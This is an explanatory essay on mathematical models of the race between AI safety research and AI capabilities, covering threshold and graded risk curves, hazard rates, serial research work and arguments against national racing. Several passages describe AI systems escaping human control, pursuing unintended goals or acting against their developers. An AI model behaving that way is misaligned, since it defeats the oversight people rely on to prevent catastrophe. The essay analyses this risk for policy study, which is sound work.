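# Binary and graded safety in models of the race between AI safety and AI capabilities

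## What a model of the race between safety and capabilities contains

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. A large part of it is alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, such as write better software or run longer projects without help. People who worry about an AI catastrophe often describe the two efforts as a race. They think disaster is likely if AI becomes powerful enough to do irreversible damage before researchers know how to align it, and much less likely if safety work is far enough along by then. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have written small mathematical models of this race, mostly to work out how much safety research is worth and whether slowing AI development would help. Races between companies or countries have a separate literature, which is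 relevant here when rivalry shortens the time left for safety research.

The catastrophe in these models is usually a loss of human control over AI. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats this loss as irreversible and assumes that the danger rises with capability, because a more capable model is more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape control. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives a reason to fear that people will learn how to build a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, before they learn how to align it. A safe superintelligence requires solving both problems, while a dangerous one requires solving only the first.

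A model of the race needs a stock of safety work that researchers add to, a level of AI capability that grows towards a dangerous point, and a rule that turns the two into a probability of catastrophe. Models differ only in detail on the stock and the capability level, but they use different kinds of rule. In a threshold model, people avoid catastrophe only if the stock reaches a required amount, A, in time. In a graded model, the probability of catastrophe falls gradually as the stock grows.

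The difference matters in practice in late 2026. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put off the initial training of its next model until at least January. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three bills before the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. Whether, and how much, the months gained in these ways lower the chance of catastrophe depends on the shape of the rule.

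### Capability and the deadline

The simplest way to represent capability is as a single date, the deadline T, when AI capable of causing an irreversible catastrophe either arrives or is launched. McAleese takes this approach, assuming that superintelligence appears in some year and asking which year would be best for humanity's chances.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the path of capability instead of a date. Capability is an index that starts at 0 with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends at 1 with an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A laboratory divides its compute (the chips and data centres that AI work runs on) among capability research, safety research and paying customers. Progress depends on how much compute goes to capability research and on how good the laboratory's current model is, because the models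 do some of the research. In a scenario that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, capability rises from 0 to 1 in 18 months at full speed, and from 0.5 to 1 in the last three.

On a path like that, people partly choose the date of dangerous AI. A laboratory that moves compute out of capability research reaches dangerous AI later, but its research slows proportionally less than its compute shrinks. Gan assumes that research speed varies with the square root of compute, so a laboratory that halves its research compute still moves at about 71 percent of its former pace.

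(Gan also uses the word "deadline", for something else: a cap on how many months late any capability milestone may arrive, which stands in for a rival who is catching up.)

### The safety stock

The safety stock, S, is the amount of useful safety work accumulated by a given time. If researchers add a fixed amount every year, S at the deadline is that amount multiplied by the number of years. A method that fails on the system that finally proves dangerous does not count as useful, so it adds nothing to S, however much effort went into it.

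Steady growth is a simplification, and McAleese lists reasons growth might not be steady. Progress may slow once researchers have solved the easy problems, or speed up as more people join the field. Work done close to the deadline may also be worth more, because researchers can experiment on systems that resemble the dangerous one instead of guessing at its design. He guesses, without offering data, that these effects combine to make growth roughly linear.

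In Gan's model, the stock of safety knowledge depends on the share of compute that goes to safety research, with strongly diminishing returns. Half of the ordinary growth in knowledge needs no dedicated compute, since it comes from sources such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Under these illustrative settings, a laboratory that moved all its compute into safety research, twenty times the usual share, would learn only about 2.7 times as fast. Gan also makes the substantial assumption that knowledge persists, so what researchers learn from today's models still protects people from much stronger ones later.

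Rivalry also affects the stock. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) draws on a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research extends a "safety range" while AI research in general pushes forward a "capability frontier". Developers who hurry spend less time at each level of capability, so they reach each level having done less safety work. Fierce competition also pulls people and AI labour away from safety research. Both effects reduce S at the deadline, but a model with a fixed yearly rate of safety work captures only the loss of time.

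Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, which brings the deadline closer. Most simple models leave this effect out.

The units of S are difficult to choose because nobody can count alignment insights like physical objects. McAleese avoids the problem by measuring progress in percentage points of risk. Gan measures knowledge by the protection it gives, so adding about 0.69 to the stock halves the danger from any given model. Both choices make the mathematics workable, but Gan admits that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes.

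### From the stock to a probability

The risk curve, R(S), gives the probability of catastrophe when the safety stock at the deadline is S. The success curve, 1 − R(S), gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe. In a threshold model, the risk curve drops abruptly at A, while in a graded model it slopes downward and may be steep in some places and nearly flat in others.

The line could also be flat, which would mean that safety work changes nothing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues against that view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that people can make the risks very small, though never precisely zero.

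McAleese estimates how existential risk falls with alignment research, using almost no data. With no alignment work, he thinks, the chance that a superintelligence would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably final) could be 90 percent or more. The philosopher Toby Ord, who expected humanity to make a serious effort to reduce the risk from AI, had put it at about 10 percent this century. Some alignment work existed in 2022 but not much, so McAleese settled on 50 percent for a superintelligence built that year. He then supposes that each further year of research would cut the risk by about one percentage point, bringing it close to zero after about 50 years. He suggests calling the problem solved at roughly 1 in 1,000, so "solved" in his model is the end of a steady decline, with no sudden drop in risk. He describes the estimates as very uncertain and defends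 them only as being within a factor of ten or so, which he thinks is enough for comparing AI with other dangers.

With a risk curve in hand, the value of safety work has an exact meaning. The marginal value of safety work is the drop in the probability of catastrophe from one more unit in the stock:

marginal value = R(S) − R(S + 1)

The value of delay is the corresponding drop when the deadline moves back, say by a year, and researchers go on working in the meantime:

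value of one year's delay = R(S at T) − R(S at T + 1 year)

If researchers add g units a year and the curve is close to straight over those g units, a year of their work is worth about g times as much as a single unit. Where the curve bends sharply, the two values have to be calculated separately.

The two quantities also correspond to different things a laboratory can do. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two sources of extra compute for safety research. Taking compute from customers raises the safety stock without changing any capability date. Taking it from the laboratory's own capability research raises the stock and also delays dangerous AI, which gives all the other safety work more time.

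The delay formula counts only what the extra year adds to the stock, but a full accounting also subtracts any danger that year brings. McAleese does this for risks unrelated to AI, which an aligned superintelligence might be able to remove. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural threats carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percentage points a year, which is far smaller than the one-point annual reduction in risk he attributes to alignment research. Engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers could be far larger than the natural ones. His rule is that delay makes sense as long as all these risks together add less danger in a year than alignment research removes.

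People who publicly argue for slowing down often say that delay is valuable without estimating how valuable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This amounts to saying that the risk curve could fall steeply over that year or two of work, but he doesn't give a curve.

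### Danger that is spread over time

R(S) is enough when all the danger comes at one moment, such as the launch of a single decisive system. If the danger lasts for months or years, a model needs a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet.

Hazard rates add up over time, and the total is the cumulative hazard, H. Suppose the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year. The cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of catastrophe within the year is slightly less than 12 percent, because a catastrophe that has already happened in March cannot happen again in June. To get the exact figure, cut the year into very short stretches, take the chance of getting through each one safely, and multiply those chances together. The product is e^(−H), so

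P = 1 − e^(−H)

and with H = 0.12 that gives about 11 percent.

P and H are nearly equal when the hazard is small, but they differ a lot at the levels some forecasters fear. A hazard of 0.1 a month for a year gives H = 1.2 and a probability of about 70 percent, the same as a hazard of 1.2 a month for a single month. The full-speed path in Gan's scenario ends at a rate of 1.2 a month. A hazard rate can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of catastrophe over that whole path at 75 percent, which corresponds to H of about 1.39. Safety work that halved this cumulative hazard would lower the probability to 50 percent, not to 37.5 percent. Surveys of AI researchers, which Gan cites for comparison, report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for comparable outcomes. At 5 percent, halving the hazard very nearly halves the probability.

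Danger can build up in two ways, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have been the first to distinguish, according to the EA Forum reference entry *State vs. step risk*. State risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, each extra month in a house with faulty wiring is another month in which a fire might start. Step risk, also called transition risk, comes from making a change. A surgical patient, for instance, faces the danger of the anaesthetic once, and postponing the operation does not multiply that danger.

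Whether to hurry depends heavily on whether AI is more like a state risk or a step risk. A state risk is a reason to get out of the dangerous condition soon. A step risk is not in itself a reason to go sooner or later, so the case for waiting depends on whether people use the time to make the step safer. The EA Forum entry suggests that AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. McAleese agrees, arguing that the danger spikes when the first superintelligence appears, and that afterwards either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned superintelligence removes the remaining risks.

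Gan treats AI as a mixture. Training a stronger model is a step, because nobody yet knows its properties. Having a model of a given capability in use is a state, because each month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. In symbols, the hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where F is the current level of capability, h is the state hazard per month at that level, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and speed is how fast capability is rising. The last factor is the protection from the safety stock, in units where adding 0.69 halves the hazard. If S never changed, a laboratory that slowed down would face the same total step hazard and more state hazard, since it would spend longer at every level. So slowing down can lower the total danger only through the growth of S. How the two kinds of hazard split is anyone's guess at present, and Gan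 simply divides them equally.

### An example with round numbers

Suppose safety researchers start from nothing and add 10 units of useful work a year, and that dangerous AI arrives in 10 years. The safety stock when it arrives is then S = 10 × 10 = 100. These figures are illustrative.

One question is how much an extra unit of safety work is worth if the deadline stays the same, so that S is 101 instead of 100. The other is how much an extra year is worth if researchers keep the same pace, so that dangerous AI arrives in year 11 and S is 110. The answers depend on where A lies, or on how R(S) falls between 100 and 110.

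## Safety as a problem solved or unsolved by a deadline

The threshold model comes down to one condition on the safety stock at the deadline:

S(T) ≥ A

The risk curve is a step, with R(S) = 1 when S is even slightly below A and R(S) = 0 when S is at or above A. A softer version might put the risk at 90 percent below A and 10 percent above it, which makes the step smaller but doesn't move it.

Nobody knows A, the amount of safety work alignment requires, and that uncertainty changes the advice a good deal, but the case where A is known shows what the step itself implies. Suppose alignment requires 150 units, and the safety researchers, who add 10 units a year, have 100 when dangerous AI arrives in year 10. One more unit does not prevent the catastrophe, and neither does a delay of one year or even four, which brings the total to only 140. A five-year delay brings it to 150 and prevents the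 catastrophe entirely.

The same four options look quite different for other values of A:

| Required amount, A | Outcome with a stock of 100 | One more unit | One year's delay | Five years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Safe | Worth nothing | Worth nothing | Worth nothing |
| 101 | Catastrophe | Worth everything | Worth everything | Worth everything |
| 105 | Catastrophe | Worth nothing | Worth everything | Worth everything |
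| 150 | Catastrophe | Worth nothing | Worth nothing | Worth everything |
| 160 | Catastrophe | Worth nothing | Worth nothing | Worth nothing |

In the row for 150, each of the five years of delay matters as much as the fifth. Without any one of them the stock ends at 140, so each year makes the difference only if the other four also happen. The same is true of money. A foundation that pays for 10 extra units achieves nothing by itself, but it prevents the catastrophe if other people supply the remaining 40.

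Extra people can also substitute for extra time here. If the field grew by half and produced 15 units a year, it would reach 150 in year 10 without any delay. Once the stock has passed A, further safety work has no value, so someone who was sure of having passed it would have no safety reason to wait.

### Research that also brings the deadline closer

The running example leaves out safety research that also speeds up AI development. Someone who studies why a model misbehaves may also find out how to make it work better, and then has to decide whether publishing does more good than harm. A comment on the online forum LessWrong contains a threshold model for this decision.

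A new paper adds *a* units of alignment research and *c* units of capabilities research. AI arrives when the world has accumulated C units of capabilities research, and it is aligned only if the world has also accumulated A units of alignment research by then. Everyone else produces the two kinds in a fixed ratio, R units of alignment research for each unit of capabilities research. (This R is a plain number, not the risk curve.)

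Without the paper, the rest of the world does all C units of capabilities research and produces R × C units of alignment research along the way. People succeed if R × C ≥ A, which is the same as R ≥ A/C. With the paper, the rest of the world has only C − c units of capabilities research left to do before AI arrives, so the final stock of alignment research is

a + R(C − c) = RC + (a − Rc)

The paper changes the stock by a − Rc, which is its own alignment content minus the alignment research that others would have done in the time it used up. The change is positive exactly when a/c > R.

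A positive change isn't enough to matter, though. The paper alters the outcome only if A lies between RC and RC + (a − Rc), and since a single paper is tiny beside all the research that leads to dangerous AI, that happens only where A/C is very close to R. If A/C is well above R, the world fails with or without the paper. If it is well below R, the world succeeds either way. (The comment has these two cases the wrong way round, evidently by a slip, since its own rule about a/c requires this order.)

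Suppose dangerous AI needs 1,000 units of capabilities research and the world produces 100 a year, along with 10 units of alignment research, so R is 0.1. Dangerous AI then arrives after ten years, with a stock of 100 units of alignment research. A paper with 2 units of alignment and 10 of capabilities brings AI forward by about five weeks. Other people therefore do 1 unit less alignment research before it arrives, and the stock ends at 101. A paper with 2 units of alignment and 30 of capabilities reduces other people's contribution by 3 units and leaves the stock at 99. The first paper prevents a catastrophe if A is 101, the second causes one if A is 100, and neither changes the outcome if A is 150.

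An author who knows the ratio of alignment to capabilities in the rest of the world's work should compare a paper with that ratio, while one who knows the required ratio, A/C, should compare it with A/C. Suppose a paper adds 12 units of alignment and 100 of capabilities, a ratio of 0.12. If its author knows that the rest of the world works at 0.1 but has little idea of A, the paper looks good, because it raises the stock of alignment from 100 to 102, which could be decisive. If the author instead knows that A is 150 and A/C is 0.15, but not what ratio the rest of the world will achieve, the paper looks bad. It can matter only if the world's ratio turns out to be about 0.15, and in that case the world would reach 150 without the paper but only 147 with it.

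An earlier version of the model uses the second yardstick. In *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, Gooen and Shovelain (2015) assume that the outcome depends on whether the world first completes the research needed for friendly AI (FAI), an older term for AI whose values humans would favour, or the research needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do all the intellectual tasks a human can. In their example, 2,000 units of friendliness research and 200 units of general AI research remain, so a project must produce more than 10 units of the first for each unit of the second to help. A mathematics paper with a ratio of 11 to 1 meets this threshold, but a project to simulate a rat, with a ratio of 6 to 1, does not, even though most of what it produces is safety research.

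Gooen and Shovelain also work out what an organisation would have to do if it took on the whole safety problem. Say it produces f units of alignment research a year and leaks l units of capabilities research with each one, while the rest of the world produces g units of capabilities research a year. Dangerous AI arrives after C/(g + lf) years. If A/C is 10, the organisation reaches A in time only if

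f ≥ 10g / (1 − 10l)

An organisation that leaks nothing must still produce ten times as much research as the rest of the world's capabilities researchers combined. If it leaks 0.05 units for each unit it produces, the requirement doubles to twenty times. At 0.1, no output is large enough, because the organisation's leaks bring AI forward as fast as its safety work advances. Gooen and Shovelain call these numbers "a bit depressing", but they chose the inputs for illustration rather than estimating them. Their units also measure the significance of research, not the effort it takes, so producing ten times as much research need not require ten times as many people.

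The ratio has become a common way to discuss research with mixed effects. *Dual-useness is a ratio* applies it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. People had debated whether the technique was alignment or capabilities research. The post argues that it is both, and that it speeds up AI too much relative to how much it helps alignment.

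### Whether research adds up

All of these rules require that units of research add up and that one unit can replace another. The LessWrong comment itself calls this a dubious assumption. It also points out that the rule assumes the world will keep its present ratio even when success and failure are close, which is when people might be most likely to change course. Someone who thinks only an unforeseen rescue could save humanity would disregard the ratio and want to delay research of every kind, to leave as much time as possible for the rescue to happen. Another participant in the same discussion rejected the ratio rule because improving the ratio is not sufficient for survival. This is true under a threshold model, where a world that needs a ratio of 0.15 gains nothing by raising it from 0.1 to 0.14.

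Adding up pieces of research would be legitimate if each one reduced the remaining work by its own amount, regardless of what else people had done, or if the problem consisted of many separate obstacles, none of which made the others easier or harder. Capabilities research comes fairly close to this. Engineers can work separately on training data, chips and network designs, and their improvements mostly combine. Alignment research may be different, because one part of what it requires may be useless without another.

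*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* gives an example. Some researchers want to speed up the skills that would let AI systems do alignment research. People can hand over the conceptual part of that research only if the systems are both good at it and trustworthy. The post predicts that models will gain the skill anyway as they improve, and that trustworthiness will limit when people can hand over the research. If so, extra work on skill adds nothing to the useful stock, however favourable its ratio looks, because trustworthiness is the missing component.

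A commenter on Gooen and Shovelain's paper raised a related difficulty, that alignment might work by reducing the problem to ordinary AI research. People would find a design that would be safe if they had capable enough AI to build it with. The stock A then includes much of the capabilities work that the safe design needs, and research near the end leaks heavily into capabilities. Until the safe version is ready, someone has to hold capabilities sufficient for dangerous AI without using them to build it. Gooen and Shovelain's two thresholds can represent this case, but only with a ratio that worsens as the finish approaches. Another commenter called the assumption that the first threshold reached decides everything the most controversial one, "and hopefully false". If people have a long time to work with general AI as it develops, the model loses most of its use.

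### Work that only calendar time can finish

The same reader who proposed the reduction also objected that the model neglects work that has to happen in sequence. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies alignment, built a toy model around this point in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He was arguing against researchers who say that a project advances capabilities but advances alignment more.

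Soares supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, and adding people does not shorten them. Success then requires that people complete the 900 person-years of parallel work and that the deadline be at least 25 years away.

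This greatly affects what people should be willing to trade for time. Forty people with 25 years could do everything, with 36 each completing five of the short pieces and four each taking a long one. Ten thousand people with 24 years would put in 240,000 person-years and fail. Soares's example puts AGI 26 years away and imagines a project that delivers all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AGI forward by two years. Under the ratio rule, this project is very worthwhile, because it completes 90 percent of the alignment work and uses up about 8 percent of the time left before AGI. But the remaining work takes 25 years and only 24 are left, so it isn't finished in time and everyone dies.

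Soares expects theoretical work to be the serial part. Someone has to find the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals, and examples from the history of science, such as Einstein's general relativity, suggest to him that this can take one person years of concentration. Sometimes a new generation has to learn a half-right framework before anyone sees past it. Many researchers could, however, divide up the work of observing how existing systems behave. He therefore discounts the promise that money and talent will pour into alignment once dangerous AI is close. Even if they do, he expects only a handful of calendar years to remain, and adding researchers can't make up for the lack of time. He is more lenient towards theoretical research that might speed up AI, partly because it advances the serial work he thinks is in short supply.

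Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the same institute, had made a related argument about whole economies in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). He thought they probably do, because building unfriendly AI "probably parallelizes better and requires less serial depth" than building friendly AI (FAI). Faster growth would therefore help unfriendly AI more. A reply, *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, argues that economic progress should instead make work in any one area less parallel, which would favour projects that parallelise badly. For example, better tools might let each researcher get through a long chain of steps in fewer calendar years. The 25-year pieces would then shrink too, and the question would be whether they shrink faster than the time to the deadline.

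In Soares's model, the extra value of calendar time depends on serial work being the bottleneck. With a deadline 40 years away, losing two years would still leave 38, more than the 25 that the serial work needs. If only ten people were working on the parallel part, they would finish 400 of its 900 person-years over the full 40 years, and alignment would need more staff. Soares supports the factual claim that serial work is the bottleneck with historical analogies but no measurements, and he says his real picture is more complicated.

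One critic of that claim observed that all of his examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, while engineering goes much faster with many people working on it, as it does in wartime. A supporter answered that alignment has not reached the engineering stage, because nobody yet knows what doing it would involve, even in principle. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, appears to reject the idea that safety research parallelises worse than other AI research, according to a reply in *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*. There is no agreed way to test in advance who is right, because the work in question has not been done yet.

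A sharper criticism is that capabilities research may have serial steps of its own. If it does, alignment researchers who speed up only its parallel part don't bring the deadline closer, so they lose no serial time. Soares's argument works only if building dangerous AI is mostly a matter of scaling up known methods and needs few new fundamental insights. That looks more plausible now than it did in 2013, given how much of the progress since then has come from scaling. People also may not know in advance which problems are serial. If they find out by doing a lot of parallel research first, the two kinds are harder to separate in practice than in the model.

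### A threshold that rises with capability

Commenters on Soares's post also questioned whether alignment has to be finished before AI becomes powerful. One proposed "alignment escape velocity", in which researchers might have only a craft of aligning current systems but could use those systems to help work out how to align the next ones. This succeeds as long as the craft stays ahead of capabilities at every stage.

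Carlsmith includes this kind of race in the toy model in the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has developed or deployed, and its safety range is the most powerful AI it could develop or deploy safely. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. To reach superintelligence safely, a developer must extend the range until it includes superintelligence, and avoid unsafe development in the meantime.

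In terms of the safety stock, the required amount is no longer a single number. It depends on capability, F, and the condition has to hold all the way along:

S(t) ≥ A(F(t)) at every time t up to the end

Suppose capability rises by one level a year, from level 1 in year 1 to superintelligence at level 10, and that safely reaching level n takes 1.5 × n² units of safety work. Level 10 then requires 150 units, as in the earlier example, but the lower levels have requirements too. Researchers who add 10 units a year have 60 units at level 6, where they need 54, but only 70 at level 7, where they need 73.5. The frontier therefore leaves the safety range in year 7, three years before the deadline in the fixed-threshold model.

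Developers who stop whenever they are about to leave the range reach level 7 about four months late and then take two to three years for each further level. They reach level 10 in year 15, five years late, which is the same delay as with the fixed threshold. But they have to start waiting in year 7, when AI is still well short of superintelligence and the reasons for stopping may be harder to see.

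This is why Carlsmith considers risk evaluation and capability restraint as well as safety progress. Risk evaluation is how developers learn where the frontier and the range are, and capability restraint is the ability to stop in time. He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and restraint is not walking forward until the slime has gone. Even a better lamp won't protect explorers who walk into the slime before it melts. In the numerical example, the extra years and the knowledge that level 7 was out of range would not help developers who could not stop at level 6.

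Having several developers makes this harder, since each has its own range and frontier. Some may be less careful than others, and each has an incentive to take risks if it fears that another will gain power first.

Carlsmith acknowledges that, among other simplifications, his model replaces differing probabilities of risk with a single safety range and differing severities of misbehaviour with a single threshold for losing control. He also says that the difficulty of the problem is uncertain and set by nature. He measures a civilisation's competence by the range of difficulties it would survive, and he recommends marginal improvements over trying to guarantee safety at any difficulty. So the step in his model is there to help explain the dynamics, and he doesn't claim that alignment really has one.

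### Whether racing leaves less safety progress at every level

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this model in *Against racing to AGI*, which opposes the view that powerful countries should hurry to build AGI before their competitors do. The first of their two arguments about safety research is that much of its value depends on developers being able to stop. Much of the research is risk evaluation, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts, and audits that look for hidden objectives. Other work aims to make it safe to use AI systems that may be misaligned, and most researchers in that area admit that their methods will work only up to some level of capability. Both kinds of work are much less useful to a developer that can't stop when a test goes badly, and racing makes stopping harder. In the threshold model, racing therefore reduces the stock of useful research even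 if researchers do exactly the same work.

This argument is persuasive within limits. Evaluations have some value even without restraint, because they can show safety researchers what to fix, and a developer in a hurry may still repair a fault if the repair is quick. But without restraint they lose the value that comes from not launching a dangerous system.

Their second argument is about the time lost at each level of capability. They illustrate it by assuming that racing doubles the speed of AI development, which halves the time researchers have with the systems at each level. With the numbers above, racing developers reach level n after n/2 years with 5n units of safety work. These developers leave the safety range between levels 3 and 4 instead of between 6 and 7, and reach level 10 with 50 units instead of 100.

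The argument is also a reply to a common defence of speed described by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, which holds that slowing AI down would slow alignment research as well, because researchers need powerful systems to study and may need them as assistants. This would be a good objection if what mattered were safety progress per year, but what matters is safety progress per level of capability. If researchers can learn about level 8 only from a level 8 system, the months they spend with such a system become more valuable, and racing cuts those months. The dependence on frontier systems is a good reason not to spend extra years at the low levels, but it doesn't justify rushing through the high ones.

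However, this argument depends on how much safety work is done per month. The stock at a given level is the sum, over all earlier levels, of monthly safety output multiplied by the months spent at each. Racing halves those months, so it leaves a smaller stock only if monthly output less than doubles.

Researchers might run out of useful work. If each level offered only 5 units of useful experiments, and researchers finished them in six months, the other six months would add nothing and racing would lose nothing. This seems unlikely for a field with as many open problems as alignment, and if Soares is right about serial work, the loss from racing is larger than the halved time implies. But extra time at a level probably does have diminishing returns. If progress at a level grew with the square root of the time spent there, halving the time would still leave about 71 percent of the progress.

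The race might also bring in resources. A government that treats AGI as a matter of national survival could double the available computing power, and safety researchers might get their share. In Gan's model of a laboratory, doubling the compute for safety research speeds up the growth of safety knowledge by only about 21 percent. If the same held for a race, each level would still get only about 60 percent of the safety progress it would otherwise have had. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a worse result because fierce competition pulls human and AI labour into capabilities. Their claim that racing reduces safety progress at every level therefore looks right under most plausible assumptions, although the reduction need not be one half.

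Less safety progress does not necessarily mean more danger. If the required amount for level 10 is known to be 150, racing does not change the outcome, because stocks of 50 and 100 both fail. If it is 40, both succeed. Racing turns success into failure only if the requirement is above 50 and no higher than 100. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that nobody knows how much labour is enough, and that racing is a bet on the problem being comparatively easy. That is a sensible reply, but it depends on uncertainty about the threshold. Someone who was certain that alignment was very easy or nearly impossible could accept everything they say about safety progress and still not care how fast AI arrives.

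The argument is also about the speed of the whole frontier, which no single country controls. A country that slows down while its rival races gets more time at each level for its own systems but no protection from the rival's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this with a two-country payoff table in which racing alone is initially worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and restraint while the other side races 0. Because of their safety arguments, they cut the payoff from mutual racing to 1. Racing is still the better choice for each country, since it yields 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. They say they are unsure whether a country should race if it is certain that its opponent will. The case they go on to make against racing depends on showing that the prize is smaller than advocates of racing think and that countries can influence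 whether their opponents race.

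## Safety as a level that lowers risk

In a graded model no single unit of safety work settles the outcome, and how much a unit is worth depends on how steep the risk curve is at the stock researchers already have. When a unit is small compared with the whole stock, the drop R(S) − R(S + 1) is almost exactly the steepness of the curve:

marginal value = −R′(S)

Here R′(S) is the rate at which the risk changes as the stock grows. It is negative because the risk falls, so the minus sign makes the value positive.

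Suppose that in the running example catastrophe is certain without any safety work, and that every 100 units halve the risk:

R(S) = 2^(−S/100)

If researchers add 10 units of safety work a year and dangerous AI arrives in year 10, they have 100 units by then and the risk is 50 percent. One extra unit lowers the risk by about 0.35 percentage points. Delaying dangerous AI by one year gives them 110 units and lowers the risk by about 3.3 points, to 46.7 percent. A five-year delay lowers it to 35.4 percent.

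Each of those years now lowers the risk by itself. The first lowers it the most, and the fifth lowers it by about 2.5 points. A foundation that pays for 10 extra units also lowers the risk whatever others do, by 3.3 points if nobody else adds anything and by 2.5 points if others have already added 40.

### Linear, exponential and power-law curves

The simplest graded curve is a straight line:

R(S) = R₀ − bS, until the risk reaches zero

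R₀ is the risk with no safety work, and each unit of work lowers it by b percentage points, however much work came before. Risk falls in a straight line if, for example, exactly one of 200 possible flaws will cause the catastrophe, nobody knows which, and each unit of work removes one flaw. After S units, the risk is 1 − S/200. The 200th unit lowers the risk as much as the first, but further units have no effect because no flaws remain.

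On an exponential curve, each unit removes a fixed share of the risk that remains:

R(S) = R₀e^(−kS), so that −R′(S) = k × R(S)

The halving curve above is exponential, with k equal to 0.69 divided by 100, so each unit removes about 0.7 percent of the remaining risk. A unit therefore lowers risk four times as much when the risk is 80 percent as when it is 20 percent. This curve would arise if a failure caused a catastrophe only after getting past every safeguard, and each unit of work added a safeguard that stopped 0.7 percent of the failures that got past the others. If the safeguards shared a weakness, later ones would stop a smaller share of the remaining failures, and the curve would flatten sooner.

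Gan's hazard rate has the same exponential form, partly because he measures safety knowledge by the share of the hazard it removes. He puts the diminishing returns to effort in his rule for how compute becomes knowledge. Comparing two risk curves therefore requires checking their horizontal axes, because a curve drawn against money or researchers can look much flatter than one drawn against useful knowledge.

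A power law falls more slowly in the long run. In its pure form the risk is proportional to S^(−β), which goes to infinity as S approaches zero, so a usable version needs a starting amount:

R(S) = (1 + S/s₀)^(−β), so that −R′(S) = β × R(S)/(s₀ + S)

With s₀ = 100 and β = 1, the risk is 50 percent at 100 units of work, 25 percent at 300 and 12.5 percent at 700, so each halving takes twice as much work as the one before. This pattern would suit a problem in which researchers fix the common failures first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find.

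All three curves below start at 100 percent risk and fall to 50 percent at 100 units. Each cell gives the risk, then how many percentage points one more year of work (10 units) would remove.

| Safety stock | Linear, 1 − S/200 | Exponential, 2^(−S/100) | Power law, 1/(1 + S/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%; 5.0 | 100%; 6.7 | 100%; 9.1 |
| 100 | 50%; 5.0 | 50%; 3.3 | 50%; 2.4 |
| 200 | 0%; 0 | 25%; 1.7 | 33%; 1.1 |
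| 400 | 0%; 0 | 6.3%; 0.42 | 20%; 0.39 |
| 800 | 0%; 0 | 0.4%; 0.03 | 11%; 0.12 |

Early work lowers risk most on the power law and next most on the exponential, while the line gives steady returns until the risk reaches zero. In the row for 100 units, the risk is 50 percent on all three curves, but they differ by a factor of two in how much another year's work would lower it. An estimate of the risk is therefore not enough to value a delay. The order changes as work accumulates. At 800 units, a year's work lowers risk more than four times as much on the power law as on the exponential, because much more risk is left to remove.

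Owen Cotton-Barratt's work on research problems of unknown difficulty gives some general support for diminishing returns. He argued that the expected benefits should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested, so going from 100 to 200 units is worth about as much as going from 200 to 400. This rule concerns expected returns when nobody knows how hard the problem is, so it doesn't show that more effort brings gradual gains on any particular problem. The risk could also fall slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The success curve would then be S-shaped, and work in the middle would be worth most.

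Economists who study growth and catastrophe often use a power law in which people pay for safety with consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, suppose that technology at level A would allow people to consume A, and that they choose to consume only a fraction x of it. The rest of their potential consumption goes on safety, for instance by banning a profitable but risky process. The hazard rate is then

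δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α and β are both positive, and β is greater than 1 and greater than α. If β were 2, giving up the first tenth of consumption would remove 19 percent of the original hazard, and giving up the second tenth would remove another 17 percent. Better technology raises the hazard if people go on consuming the same fraction. But since β is greater than α, a society that held its consumption at a fixed amount and put all further growth into safety would see the hazard fall. The curve therefore carries an optimistic assumption about wealth, which is that a rich enough society can always buy the hazard down towards zero.

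### "Solved" as a cut-off on a slope

McAleese's August 2022 estimate starts at 50 percent and falls linearly by about one percentage point a year. It would reach about 46 percent by late 2026, though nobody has a measurement to compare with that.

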